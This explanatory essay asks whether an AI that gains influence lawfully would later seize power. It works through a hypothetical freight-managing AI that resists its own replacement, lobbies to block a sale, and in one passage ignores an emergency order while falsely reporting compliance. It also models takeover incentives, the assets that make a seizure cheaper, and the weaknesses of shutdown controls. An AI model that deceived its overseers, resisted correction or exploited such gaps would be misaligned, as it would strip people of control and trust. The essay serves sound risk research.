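# Would an AI that gains influence lawfully stop there, or later seize power by force?

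## What is in dispute when an AI gains influence lawfully

An AI system can gain influence lawfully, as people and companies do, by earning money, winning contracts, holding a post and collecting allies. Researchers on AI risk disagree about what such a system would do next if its goals conflicted with human ones. Some expect secure wealth and standing to leave it with little reason to attack anyone. Others expect it to use that wealth and standing to prepare an attack, and to strike once it is strong enough to win.

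Suppose three investors buy a regional freight company and put an AI system in charge of it. The investors hold the shares and sign the papers, while the system sets prices, plans routes, hires drivers and bargains with customers. Its makers trained it to earn a profit for owners, but the goal it learned is slightly different. It aims to grow the freight network as far and for as long as possible, and it seeks profit only to fund that growth. Nobody notices for years because the growing network is also profitable. The system breaks no law. By year ten the company carries a large part of the country's goods, several ministries depend on it, and the investors sign nearly everything the system drafts for them. Then a buyer offers them a very good price, intending to break up the network and run the pieces with a newer system.

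The freight system has three options. It can comply by drafting the sale contract and handing over the passwords. It can continue lawful accumulation, which means gaining wealth, office, contracts, trust or allies by legal means. For example, it might find the investors a better offer, or persuade a minister that a break-up would endanger food supplies. Finally, it can attempt a coercive seizure, or takeover, which means taking control against the will of humans and their institutions by force, sabotage or threat. It could lock the investors out of the company's computers and halt deliveries to the cities until the buyer withdrew. The takeovers that worry researchers would target a state or the whole world, but the AI would have the same three options.

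### Misalignment, power and the treacherous turn

The freight system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal its makers did not intend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) attributes such failures to the difficulty of specifying objectives, to training that creates unexpected behaviour, and to systems that learn the wrong goal. The makers may have meant well throughout. An AI can also become misaligned without changing. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025), Matthew Barnett imagines one that serves a billionaire faithfully until he dies. It might then resist shutdown or a transfer of control, because either would interfere with what it believes he wanted.

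An AI that wants more freight lines might also seek money and political allies because of instrumental convergence, the idea that most goals are easier to reach with more power, so agents with very different goals end up wanting the same means. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales defines power roughly as whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives, and gives money as one example. Because more money usually helps more, a system might want enormous sums and never be satisfied. Bales is not fully convinced by this argument, and guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably.

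The argument also depends on the AI's goals. In *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, Joe Carlsmith requires that the AI care about some outcome in the world, and that it care over a long enough period for a takeover to succeed and then help bring that outcome about. An assistant with five minutes to fetch a coffee has no use for a plan that takes longer. The freight system meets both conditions because the example gives it an open-ended goal. A system that cared only about this quarter's accounts would not meet the second, so most of the dispute would not apply to it.

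The freight system is seeking power from the day it wins its first contract. Both camps can accept instrumental convergence and agree that the system will seek more. They disagree about the means it will use, and about whether it will reach a point where more power is no longer worth the risk.

The best-known argument that years of good conduct prove little comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In his scenario, a driverless truck crashes and a military drone fires on civilians. As engineers build smarter systems, accidents become rarer, and the public concludes that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general AI in a closed environment, find that it becomes more cooperative with every increase in intelligence, and release it. But the trend held only while the AI was weak. Bostrom calls this reversal the treacherous turn, in which an AI that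 cooperated while weak acts against humans "without warning or provocation" because it now expects to win. It can be most confident of winning if it has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to take control of the world against all opposition.

An AI can arrive at the treacherous turn with or without a plan. It may behave well from the start in order to build strength. But Bostrom also describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it gives helpful answers and makes money, because it knows no better way to please him. Later it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of his brain would please him more reliably. If nobody can stop it, it implants them; otherwise it may hide the idea until nobody can. The freight system could therefore have been sincere for nine years. An inspector who read its every thought in year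 three would have found no plot and learned little about what it would do in year ten. The AI also doesn't have to value its own survival. If it expects its makers to build a successor with similar goals, it might accept termination, and might even fail in a reassuring way so that they trust the successor more.

According to *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, an agent below some level of capability prefers to coordinate and make mutually beneficial trades, so it may seem to have others' interests at heart. Once it passes that level, it can take what it wants by force. The entry separately lists the ability to resist operators who try to shut the agent down or change its goals. That ability might come much earlier. For example, an AI running a freight company that delivers a country's food could be very hard to shut down long before it could conquer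 anything.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) respond to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that alignment has to work on the first try because an AI able to kill everyone would succeed if it tried. Barnett and his co-authors reply that AIs will pass through a middle ground where, like Microsoft today, they are neither easy to shut off nor able to take over the world, and where people can observe problems and correct them. This is a fair point about AIs that misbehave at that stage, but it is much weaker for an AI that has good reason to behave well until the stage is over, which is the kind Bostrom describes.

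### Where lawful accumulation can end

Lawful accumulation has no fixed end, and at least three are possible.

The AI may stop at secure lawful influence, meaning influence that it holds lawfully and can expect to keep. In that case, the freight network survives, the system keeps its post, and the company becomes a large, ordinary utility. On some views of power, even this outcome has a drawback. Bales notes that AI systems in control of crucial military and economic systems could plausibly control humans if they wished to, and some philosophers count that ability as domination even if it is never used.

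It may turn to force, with ten years of money, contacts and goodwill behind the attempt.

An AI may also lawfully renegotiate the rules, step by step, until humans hold little. For example, an AI freight system might lobby for a law that lets AI systems own shares, then for one that lets them vote those shares, then for a say in how the state taxes them. A commenter on Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) compared this to regulatory capture, in which companies gain sway over the rules that bind them. The essay *On owning galaxies* argues that an advanced AI that nominally respected property rights could surely find some legally binding way to get people to sign all their property away. Once an AI has helped shape the law, an observer can learn almost nothing from the fact that it obeys the law. Renegotiation can also be close to seizure, because the AI is using a threat if people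 accept new terms out of fear of what it would do otherwise.

Not everyone regards a loss of human influence as a disaster. Barnett defends what he calls peaceful human disempowerment, in which the human share of wealth, prestige and decision-making falls, perhaps to a very low level, while people keep their rights and are not impoverished. He compares humanity to the landed aristocracy, which lost its dominance over a century or two of industrialisation, although many aristocrats profited from the new wealth. One reader objected that the aristocracy lost ground because other people earned wages, and that AIs could hardly earn more than subsistence unless the law intervened. The freight system supports this objection so far, since it owns none of the fortune it manages.

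Bales distinguishes disenfranchisement, in which humans lack influence over the course of civilisation, from incapacitation, in which people lose the power to get food and shelter and to build decent lives. Barnett's aristocrats suffer only disenfranchisement, but people who had signed everything away could suffer both.

### The two positions

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett argues that lawful accumulation can end peacefully if the law gives AI agents a carefully chosen set of rights, such as owning property and making contracts. The vast majority of misaligned AIs would then have no compelling reason to harm humans, he says, since even a system that wanted only paperclips could earn money and buy them. Guive, in *The case for AI property rights*, adds that AIs that robbed humans would each have to worry about being robbed next. Barnett acknowledges that his argument does not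 cover an AI that values theft for its own sake, and his paperclip example assumes an AI of roughly human ability. The freight system has no rights, and its owners can dismiss it with a signature. By Barnett's own account, an AI in that position has an incentive to deceive its owners, so his argument offers no assurance about year ten unless the law has changed by then.

Pessimists answer that legal rights change what an AI may lawfully do but don't remove its motive to break the law. The longest reply to Barnett's post argues that an AI that wants paperclips can get more of them if it may own property, and might get even more if it also secretly releases a pandemic. Whatever the law forbids, a capable AI that wants something it can't get legally will look for a way to break the rule or have it changed. The commenter argues that humans rarely think like this because nearly all of them have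 an inborn desire to do what the people they respect would approve of. A society of agents without that desire would have to rest on hard power, the physical or technical ability to compel others or resist compulsion, and its police and judges would be potential defectors too. The commenter concedes that such agents might cooperate strategically and that a good opportunity for betrayal might never come. But they would always be looking for one, and on this view everything they gained lawfully would mainly make a later seizure of power easier and more likely to succeed.

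Barnett's side has to show that obeying the law is still the better choice for an AI that would probably win a fight, since pessimists can accept that crime is a bad choice for an AI of human ability. It also has to show that humans would grant AIs the necessary rights and keep honouring them. This has to hold for nearly every powerful AI, because a single exception could seize power if it were strong enough. The pessimists have to show that some AI will at some time have a real chance of winning, and that it would gain enough, beyond what it already has, to justify the risk.

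Each year of growth gives the freight system more means to attack successfully and more to lose if an attack fails. The pessimists are right only if the means grow faster than the potential losses, and nothing in the idea of a treacherous turn guarantees that. Some of the disagreement may also be about timing. Barnett's paperclip maker is about as able as a person, while his critic has highly competent agents in mind, so each could be right about a different year.

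### Losing influence when no AI seeks power

The arguments so far concern an AI that chooses whether to seize power by force. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose influence without any AI making that choice. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well partly because people vote and shop, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages fall, and people have less to spend and so less influence over what is produced. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens, and companies that keep humans in charge lose to competitors that hand control to AI.

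Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. People may stay rich in absolute terms while their relative influence shrinks, or they may struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

From outside, this could look much like the outcome in which an AI rewrites the rules until humans have little power, but the two cases have different causes. If the freight system had exactly the investors' goals, the example would involve no danger of a treacherous turn. Competition would still push every rival firm to hand its own decisions to machines, which is why Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning individual AI systems is not enough.

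The processes can still reinforce each other. If a country has already handed its freight, credit and policing to machines because they were cheaper, a misaligned system would have much less power left to accumulate. It would inherit positions that took the freight manager ten years to gain.

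## How an AI would weigh staying lawful against seizing power

An AI that might defeat humanity still has to decide whether attacking is worthwhile. Shulman (2010) examined that decision in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, a response to Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist who had described an early version of instrumental convergence called "basic AI drives". Shulman argued that these drives are less threatening than they seem when an AI could plausibly defeat humanity but could not count on it. Such an AI is less likely to win if it attacks, and it has less reason to attack because cooperation compares well with a gamble it may lose.

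Better security makes a misaligned AI less likely to attack and less likely to succeed if it does, and these two effects multiply. Suppose there are ten worlds with one misaligned AI in each. The first AI would attack if it had at least a 5% chance of success, the second at 15%, and so on up to 95%. If every AI has a 90% chance of winning, nine attack and about eight succeed. If better security cuts that chance to 40%, four attack and one or two succeed. A 56% fall in the chance of winning therefore reduces the expected number of takeovers by about 80%.

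*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) lists a similar objection to the standard argument for AI takeover. Disempowering humanity would have drawbacks as well as benefits for an AI, and if the drawbacks are larger, we shouldn't expect it to try. Shulman used this idea to suggest that if people can't build robustly safe AIs, they might still build ones whose demands are easy to satisfy, and people might also credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what an AI gets from cooperation and what it would get from successful aggression.

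### Carlsmith's conditions for a takeover attempt

Joe Carlsmith worked the comparison out in more detail in *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, which he posted in July 2024. He assumes that the AI chooses rationally and judges its own chances fairly well, and he sorts the conditions for a takeover attempt into three groups. The first group, the agential prerequisites, concerns the AI's ability to plan:

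- Agentic planning capability: the AI can search over plans, choose between them by some criteria, and carry them out.
- Planning-driven behaviour: a plan really does drive what the AI does in the case at hand. A language model may be able to plan well and still produce a given answer without planning it.
- Adequate execution coherence: the AI doesn't later take up some other priority that wrecks the plan, as people do when they resolve to go to the gym every day.
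- Takeover-inclusive search: the plans it considers include one for taking over.

An AI can fail the last of these in two ways. It may never think of a takeover because the idea is so bad that the AI would reject it at once, just as a person who wants coffee doesn't consider conquering the world to be sure of getting it. Or it may overlook a plan that it would have chosen, in which case it would start plotting if the plan occurred to it. Carlsmith compares this second case to a sociopath without guilt who never happens to think of robbing an elderly neighbour.

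The goal-content prerequisites are the two conditions on the AI's goals already described: it must care about some outcome in the world (consequentialism) and care for long enough (an adequate temporal horizon). The last group, takeover-favouring incentives, has a single member, the rationality of attempting takeover. The AI has to prefer its favourite takeover plan to its favourite plan that involves no takeover, which Carlsmith calls the best benign alternative. Five factors decide that preference, and each can take a letter:

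| Carlsmith's factor | What it measures | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Non-takeover satisfaction | How much the AI values the best benign alternative | L |
| Ambition | How much it values the situation it expects after a successful takeover, leaving aside what it had to do to get there | T |
| Inhibition | How much it dislikes the things it would have to do or cause along the way | C |
| Takeover success probability | Its own estimate of the chance that its favourite takeover plan works | p |
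| Failed-takeover aversion | How much it dislikes the worlds where it tries and fails | F, the value of failure, which is low when the aversion is strong |

In a comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, Matthew Barnett wrote that the paper seemed to miss his main reason for worrying less than others do, which is that violent takeover has drawbacks and AIs have a lawful alternative. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that the framework already covers this argument under non-takeover satisfaction, at least for people who worry only about violent takeovers. He added that people who worry about any takeover would take little comfort in the possibility of a peaceful one. In Barnett's argument, resistance from other AIs and humans lowers p, the waste of war lowers T, and an AI's right to sell its labour raises L.

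### The break-even chance

Carlsmith leaves the factors in words, but they fit into one inequality. Suppose the AI maximises expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by how likely each one is. Then it should seize power if

p·T + (1 − p)·F − C > L

The left side is what the AI expects from an attempt, which succeeds with chance p and fails otherwise, less its aversion to the acts required. The right side is what it gets by staying lawful. Gathering the terms that contain p gives p·(T − F) > L − F + C. Success is worth more than failure, so both sides can be divided by T − F:

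break-even chance = (L − F + C) / (T − F)

Seizing power is the better choice only when the AI's chance of success is above this figure. If L + C is at least as large as T, the break-even chance is 100% or more, and the AI would turn down even a takeover that was certain to work. If L + C is no larger than F, the AI would lose nothing by failing, so any chance of success is enough.

Subtracting C once, whether the attempt succeeds or fails, is a simplification. Carlsmith counts inhibition only when the takeover succeeds, and he doesn't assume that it combines with the other factors in a simple way. Subtracting C only on success changes the formula to (L − F)/(T − C − F), which still rises as inhibition grows. Carlsmith also thinks it far from obvious that AIs will reason by expected value, though the classic arguments for AI risk rest on that assumption.

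The freight system's choice in year ten illustrates each variable. Suppose the system values an intact network that lasts at 60, one that the buyer has broken up at 5, control of all the country's transport at 90, and a failed revolt at 0. If its only lawful option were to hand over the passwords, L would be 5, and it would gain from a revolt with any chance of success above 6%. But it can also lobby the minister. If lobbying has an even chance of stopping the sale, L is 32.5 and the break-even chance is 36%. An aversion worth 10 to cutting off a city's food would raise the break-even chance to 47%. The term "best benign alternative" matters because one good lawful option can greatly raise the chance of success an AI would need to gain from a revolt.

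*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models the same two options mathematically. An AI earns a fixed reward at every step while it runs. Under human control, it faces a fixed chance of permanent shutdown at each step. It can instead confront its overseers and escape their control, which loses it a fixed amount of reward once but lets it collect the reward at every step forever after. In the main example, the shutdown chance is 1% per step, and the AI values a reward that comes one step later 99% as much. Staying under control is then worth about 50 steps' reward, and escaping is worth 99 steps' reward minus the one-time loss. The AI therefore confronts its overseers unless that loss exceeds about 49 steps' reward.

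Saklakov concludes that, without strong alignment or institutional safeguards, a capable and far-sighted AI will choose confrontation by default. However, his model assumes that a takeover attempt always succeeds. Putting his figures into the break-even formula, with failure worth nothing and no other losses, gives (50 − 0)/(99 − 0), or about 51%. So the AI that looked almost certain to attack would hold back if it put its chance of success below that. The model also counts only the safety from shutdown that the AI gains by takeover, not any extra resources. Including those would lower the break-even figure.

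### What lawful gains do to the break-even chance

A richer and better-connected AI would usually have a better chance, p, of winning a fight. It would also get more from staying lawful, which raises L and therefore the break-even chance. Growing influence makes an attack more attractive if p rises faster than the break-even chance. Which one rises faster depends heavily on what the AI wants.

Suppose that a successful seizure gives the AI 90% of the world's resources, that a failed one leaves it with nothing, and that it has no inhibitions, so F and C are both zero. The break-even chance is then L/T, which depends on the AI's goal. With a linear goal, twice the resources are worth twice as much, as they might be to a system that wants as many paperclips as possible. A satiable goal is one that modest resources satisfy almost fully. A simple formula for it gives a share s of the world's resources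 the value s/(s + 0.01), so a 1% share is worth 0.5 and a 10% share about 0.91, out of a maximum of about 0.99.

| Lawful share of the world's resources | Break-even chance, linear goal | Break-even chance, satiable goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1% | about 51% |
| 30% | about 33% | about 98% |
| 60% | about 67% | about 99% |

At a 30% share, for example, the linear AI needs a 33% chance of success (0.30/0.90) for seizing power to be worth it. The satiable AI values 30% of the world at 0.968 and 90% at 0.989, so it needs a 98% chance (0.968/0.989).

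For the linear AI, each extra percentage point of lawful share raises the break-even chance by about 1.1 points. Growing richer therefore brings it closer to attacking only if each extra point of share adds more than 1.1 points to its chance of winning. Nobody has measured that relationship, and it could easily go either way. Suppose one linear AI has a 0.5% chance of winning when it holds 1% of the world, 25% when it holds 30%, and 80% when it holds 60%. It would attack only when it held 60%, so lawful growth would have made it dangerous, as the pessimists predict. Suppose another has chances of 0.5%, 50% and 60% at the same shares. It also gets stronger at every stage, but it would attack when it held 30% and not when it held 60%, because by then it would have too much to lose.

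The first row of the table implies that a linear AI with almost nothing would attack even if it were very unlikely to succeed. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, calls a scenario of this kind the wars of the desperate AIs. Many groups build AIs that are misaligned and not yet very capable. Each AI suspects that some rival may be more capable, and reasons that its chance of getting what it wants is even lower if it does nothing. So each AI attacks although it expects to lose, and they do catastrophic damage before society contains them all. Sotala adds that an AI's first defection might aim at independence rather than world conquest. Carlsmith likewise applies his framework to smaller moves, such as resisting shutdown or copying itself out of its owners' reach. The AI gains less from these moves, but they may be much more likely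 to succeed, so it could find a small unlawful step worthwhile long before it would find a takeover worthwhile.

Giving the satiable AI the first 1% of the world raises its break-even chance of winning from zero to 51%, while doubling its share from 30% to 60% adds less than two points. Humans could therefore remove most of this AI's reason to attack by giving it a small share, which fits Shulman's advice to prefer systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy. Further wealth adds very little restraint, though it may still increase the AI's chance of winning.

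The table also assumes that the AI wins a world in good condition. Carlsmith contrasts being offered a peaceful, flourishing kingdom with having to bomb it flat to get it. If the war destroys half of everything, victory yields 45% of the world's present resources instead of 90%. A linear AI with a lawful 30% would then need a 67% chance of winning, and one with a lawful 60% would refuse even a certain victory. Having to share with allies also makes seizing power less attractive. If three AIs must join forces and split the 90% equally, an AI that already holds 30% has nothing to gain. Carlsmith considers the neglect of such coalitions an important weakness in the classic arguments.

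### Two examples from the forum debate

In an exchange with Barnett on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic supposed that an AI could get 10²² paperclips from a successful takeover but only 10¹⁸ from earning money and buying them, and concluded that it would prefer takeover even with a 10% chance of success. This is correct if value is linear in paperclips and failure yields nothing. Under those assumptions, the AI would prefer takeover at any chance of success above 0.01% (10¹⁸/10²²), a thousandth of the critic's figure.

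The result comes almost entirely from assuming that conquest would yield 10,000 times as much as trade. Barnett replied that he saw no reason to think so. He argued that among humans, force is usually not the easier way to get what one wants, and that the United States does better by trading with small nations for their resources than it would by occupying them. He thought that being much stronger than someone makes coercion feasible but not necessarily profitable. The critic's ratio would fit an AI whose lawful share was a ten-thousandth of what conquest would bring, but it would be far too high for one that already owned a third of the world economy, since conquest could at most triple what it had.

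Changing the goal matters as much as changing the ratio. Suppose the paperclip maker were satiable, and half satisfied with 10¹⁵ paperclips. The 10¹⁸ it could make lawfully would then give it 99.9% of the value it could ever get. Takeover would be worth trying only with a 99.9% chance of success, far above the critic's 10%.

The second example is Barnett's own. He compared two bets on control over the universe. The first gives a 99% chance of 1% control, the second gives a 10% chance of 90% control, and both otherwise give nothing. If value is linear, the second bet is about nine times better, because its expected control is 9% against 0.99% for the first. Barnett accepted that the second is better in that case, but said he would still prefer the first under a wide variety of assumptions. Under the satiable formula, the first bet is five times better, with an expected value of 0.495 against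 0.099.

Barnett was describing his own preferences, in a discussion of how much weight people should give to linear value. His preferences are easy to share, since 1% of the universe is far more than any person could use. But an AI doesn't have human appetites unless its training produces something like them, and an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would always take the second bet. His example shows why a satiable agent would stay lawful, but not whether AIs will be satiable.

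### What kind of goal an AI might have

The freight system's open-ended goal is close to linear. The classic arguments often make a similar assumption, that an AI will care about the whole future of the universe. Carlsmith considers this a weak point. Companies will want AIs that can pursue results over fairly long periods, such as earning money over the next year. That is a reason to expect goals with a horizon of about a year, but much less reason to expect goals that cover all of space and time, unless people train AIs to have them.

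An AI may also care about more than one thing. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to spend the coming week with their family and also to make a single paperclip. Taking over the world would let them check the paperclip repeatedly, but only after a month of hacking and building away from home. They would do much better to stay home and be slightly less sure about the paperclip. In the formula, anything the AI would have to give up to take over reduces T or increases C. A misaligned AI with several ordinary attachments could therefore be much less dangerous than one with a single overriding aim, even if neither shared human values.

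Pessimists sometimes answer that most possible goals would favour takeover. Carlsmith repeats a counterargument he first heard from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but factories produce working cars because they don't choose arrangements at random. Training could likewise produce AIs that don't favour takeover if it can select among goals precisely enough. Carlsmith treats whether training is that precise as an open empirical question, and the answer may matter more than any of the arithmetic above.

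### When seizing power is nearly free

Carlsmith reconstructs the classic argument that AIs will take over, which he finds in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and much of Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, from five premises. First, people will build AIs that meet his prerequisites for agency and goal content. Second, some of these AIs will be able to take over the world very easily, by a very wide variety of methods and with a very high chance of success. Third, most goals that meet the prerequisites will give an AI at least some preference for having taken over. Fourth, with so many methods available, the AI will find one that its inhibitions don't rule out. Fifth, success is so likely that the AI's dislike of failure hardly matters.

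The second premise reduces the rule to T > L. It puts p close to 1, which removes F from the calculation, and it puts C close to zero, because the AI can pick whichever method it minds least. The third premise then only has to establish that T is greater than L, even slightly.

Bostrom imagined an AI with the goal of making at least one paperclip, which takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has succeeded and make spares. This AI values the probability that at least one paperclip exists. If making one and inspecting it carefully brings that probability to 99.9%, and using the whole world's resources for inspection and spares would bring it to 99.9999%, then takeover gains the AI about a tenth of a percentage point. An AI that maximises expected value will take over the world even for that small gain if takeover is certain to work and has no downside for it. Under those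 conditions a modest goal doesn't prevent takeover, because there is always a little doubt left to reduce.

Carlsmith finds the example's silliness instructive because it shows how little risk Bostrom attaches to conquest. Carlsmith then supposes that a takeover attempt carries at least a 1% chance that humans shut the AI down and destroy its paperclip. At 1%, the figures above give a 99.0% probability that a paperclip exists if the AI attempts a takeover and 99.9% if it stays lawful, so the AI does not attempt one.

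Carlsmith concludes that the classic argument depends very heavily on takeover being easy. If the chance of success is substantially below 100%, whether an AI would attempt takeover depends on its ambition, how bad failure would be for it, and how much more it would gain from success than from its best benign alternative. Inhibitions are also harder to evade when takeover is difficult. An AI that can take over in a thousand ways can probably find one that its training never taught it to avoid. If it could succeed only by hacking data centres or lying to people, training it against those acts would block much more, and Carlsmith thinks that even fairly imprecise training might sometimes be enough. But an AI with too many inhibitions would be of little use to anyone.

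One reply is that the AIs to fear are the stronger ones that someone will eventually build, which could take over easily and in many ways, and to which the classic argument will fully apply. Carlsmith agrees that the situation would be extremely scary if such systems existed. He thinks it may be possible to avoid giving any single AI a decisive strategic advantage, but is less hopeful about preventing a group of AIs with different values from acquiring one together. He also argues that the incentives of earlier, weaker systems matter, because if those systems have reason to cooperate, people can use their work to improve alignment research, cybersecurity and methods of control before the stronger systems arrive.

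Even against the stronger systems, the kind of goal an AI has matters. If each of the two AIs in the table lawfully held 60% of the world's resources and had a 99.9% chance of successfully seizing power, both would do so if they had no inhibitions. But the satiable AI would gain only about 0.4% of the maximum value it could have, so a slight aversion to violence would stop it. The linear AI would gain almost another 30% of the world's resources, so only an aversion strong enough to outweigh that gain would stop it.

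## How lawful holdings can make a later seizure cheaper

By year ten, the freight system controls trucks, warehouses, a large budget and most of the country's food deliveries. Pessimists argue that holdings like these make a later seizure easier, whether or not the AI acquired them for that purpose. The argument is much stronger for some holdings than others, because they differ in how much they would help an attempt and how easily humans could take them away first.

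### What each asset adds

Money is the most flexible asset because it can buy the others. The freight system can rent computers, hire engineers and pay lobbyists under contracts that look ordinary. But money in a bank depends on records that other people keep. A court can freeze the account within hours, and the investors can withdraw the system's authority to spend. Money therefore improves an AI's chance of seizing power only if the AI spends it before the attempt begins.

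Computing power lets an AI run more copies of itself, think for longer and do research, including research on weapons or on its own improvement. Humans can take it back by cutting the electricity to a data centre, if they know which one the AI is using. An engineer in the forum debate on Barnett's views described a stricter control, in which a small separate chip would check the digital signature on an AI model and withhold power from the main processors if the signature was wrong. Many computers already check their operating systems in a similar way at start-up. The engineer thought that, in theory, no AI could break this control, however capable it was. But it would work only on machines fitted with the chip, and only while humans kept the signing key. Servers that the freight system bought through a subsidiary might well lack the chip.

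Robots and factories let an AI act physically. An AI that depends on human technicians to repair power lines and replace broken parts would struggle to survive its own revolt, but robots that do this work remove that dependence. Control matters more than ownership, because an AI that runs a freight system could block a motorway with self-driving trucks it doesn't own. Humans can recover such machines by regaining control of their software. If that fails, they have to use force, which gets harder as the number of machines grows.

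A military or administrative post gives an AI the power to issue orders. How much this helps in a seizure depends on who receives the orders. Human soldiers may refuse an illegal order, and a minister can dismiss the AI from its post. But if the soldiers are machines that take instructions through the AI, it can still command them after it is dismissed, until somebody manages to lock it out.

Some positions also make possible the AI version of regulatory capture that Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, described. An AI advising a transport ministry could recommend fewer inspections of automated depots simply to save money, years before it had any use for an uninspected depot. A later government could restore the inspections, but only if it noticed that they mattered.

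The freight system also gains private information through its work, such as how many days of fuel each hospital keeps, where the army sends its supplies, and which official asked for a favour. This information is useful in almost any plan and takes almost no resources to keep. Humans can't revoke it, but they can make it out of date by moving stocks, changing codes and replacing people, if they know what the AI has learned.

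Human allies can do physical work for an AI, vote for what it wants and warn it of threats. Commenting on Christiano's post about AI catastrophe, Vanessa Kosoy said she could easily imagine a takeover that worked mostly through persuasion and manipulation, with any fighting mostly between humans. But allies can change their minds. A union leader who joined the freight system's campaign against a break-up might refuse to help it blockade a city. An AI would therefore have less support for an unlawful cause than for a lawful one, perhaps much less.

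Dependence differs from the other assets because it consists of other people's lack of alternatives, not something the AI holds. It helps the AI by making humans hesitate to shut it down. Suppose a government would lose 1,000 units of value in a takeover and 10 units by switching the freight system off, because another company could handle most deliveries within days. If it weighs expected losses, it should switch the system off once it thinks the chance of a takeover exceeds 1%. If all the other companies had closed and the government would lose 200 units to shortages in a shutdown, it should wait until the chance exceeds 20%. The AI could then behave far more suspiciously without being shut down, although it would be no stronger and have no new legal rights.

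A court order cannot end human dependence on an AI. People can reduce that dependence by maintaining spare trucks, trained drivers and a rival system, but someone has to pay for these every year, and in most years the spending will look like waste.

### Christiano's scenario

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano combines several of these assets in *What failure looks like* (2019). The first part of his post describes humans slowly losing control as AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as raising profit or lowering reported crime. The second part describes how a sudden loss of control could follow, which he calls "going out with a bang."

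An AI could start seeking influence during training. Developers search through a vast number of ways for a system to behave and keep those that score well. Some of these might lead the system to preserve and expand its own influence. A system that did this and understood its situation would also score well, because performing well is a good way to gain influence. Christiano does not know how often this would happen. It could be common because many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is very specific. But training changes systems gradually, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. If its grasp of the intended goal were still imperfect later on, though, training could improve its score just as well by making it seek more influence as by correcting the goal. Christiano finds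 influence-seeking "very plausible" by default, and thinks it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

Once influence-seeking AI systems exist, they may be very difficult to remove. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem straightforward, seeming straightforward becomes the best way to gain influence. Christiano compares efforts to detect and suppress influence-seekers to an immune system, and says they work only while the inspectors understand something that the influence-seekers don't. When AI systems can outthink human inspectors, the inspectors must also be AIs, and training could make those AIs seek influence too.

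In Christiano's account, influence-seeking systems do useful work early on and look harmless. They earn money for themselves and their owners, give policy advice sensible enough that people ask for more, and help people feel happy. Occasionally one fails badly. An automated company might take its customers' money and disappear, or a law-enforcement system might start seizing resources to avoid being switched off. People would broadly understand the danger, but they would disagree about its size and fixing it might be expensive, so they might wait for a clear warning. If they are good at stopping small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one that would persuade them to do more.

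Eventually society reaches a point where it could not recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems stop working as intended at about the same time. Until then, good behaviour had been the best way for influence-seeking systems to gain influence, but now they care more about what they will control after a collapse. Christiano expects the failure to come during a period of unusual vulnerability, such as a war between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems go wrong in response to the shock and make it worse, which exposes more systems to conditions unlike any they met in training. Frightened people also make mistakes. The collapse might look like an ordinary disaster or war, especially since some humans would sympathise with the AIs, but the survivors would share the world with powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably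 couldn't get rid of.

The freight system could take part in this without having planned it. Suppose a cyberattack disables the country's banks in year ten, and the government orders the system to send all its trucks to a few cities. Obeying would dismantle the network that the system was built to expand. In year three, the system would have obeyed such an order, because the investors would otherwise have replaced it. Now nobody can replace it during the emergency, so it keeps the trucks on their usual routes and reports that it is complying.

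Christiano also describes a version without an obvious catastrophe. As armies, police forces and government offices become automated, leaders might discover that they no longer control them, for example when a general's order is ignored. Leaders would respond through the same automated institutions, so their response might fail in the same way.

### Who holds the weapons

Carl Shulman, whose 2010 paper compared an AI's gains from aggression and cooperation, objected in the comments that Christiano's wording misled readers into thinking the scenarios involved no robot armies. Shulman argued that any army worth having by then would be robotic, so AIs in conflict with humanity would command military force that even a united humanity could not overcome. An article in Vox had taken "influence" to mean influence over people, like a lobbyist's. Christiano agreed that the article was wrong and that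 control of the military was a central example of what he meant by influence.

They still differed over emphasis. Christiano thought failure would come before a robot army could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to lose. He also worried that readers who pictured such a war would treat human unity as a solution, when he thought it would only delay failure. Shulman accepted that AIs could use other tools to the same end and could act earlier against a divided humanity. He wanted readers to see that each route ended with AIs controlling the means of force.

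Barnett outlined his case that AIs would go on trading and compromising within the law indefinitely, and a commenter asked who would have hard power in that system. The commenter wrote that parties with hard power have very often chosen to expropriate other people's property or tax it heavily. The owners may then decide that they need their own hard power to prevent this.

This comment implies that a law-abiding AI has a reason to acquire guards and weapons purely to protect what it lawfully owns. Those guards and weapons would also give it the means to attack, and an observer could not tell from the purchases which purpose they served. But the comment also implies that lawful wealth without hard power leaves an AI exposed, so an AI that grew rich while humans kept control of every weapon would not be much closer to being able to seize power.

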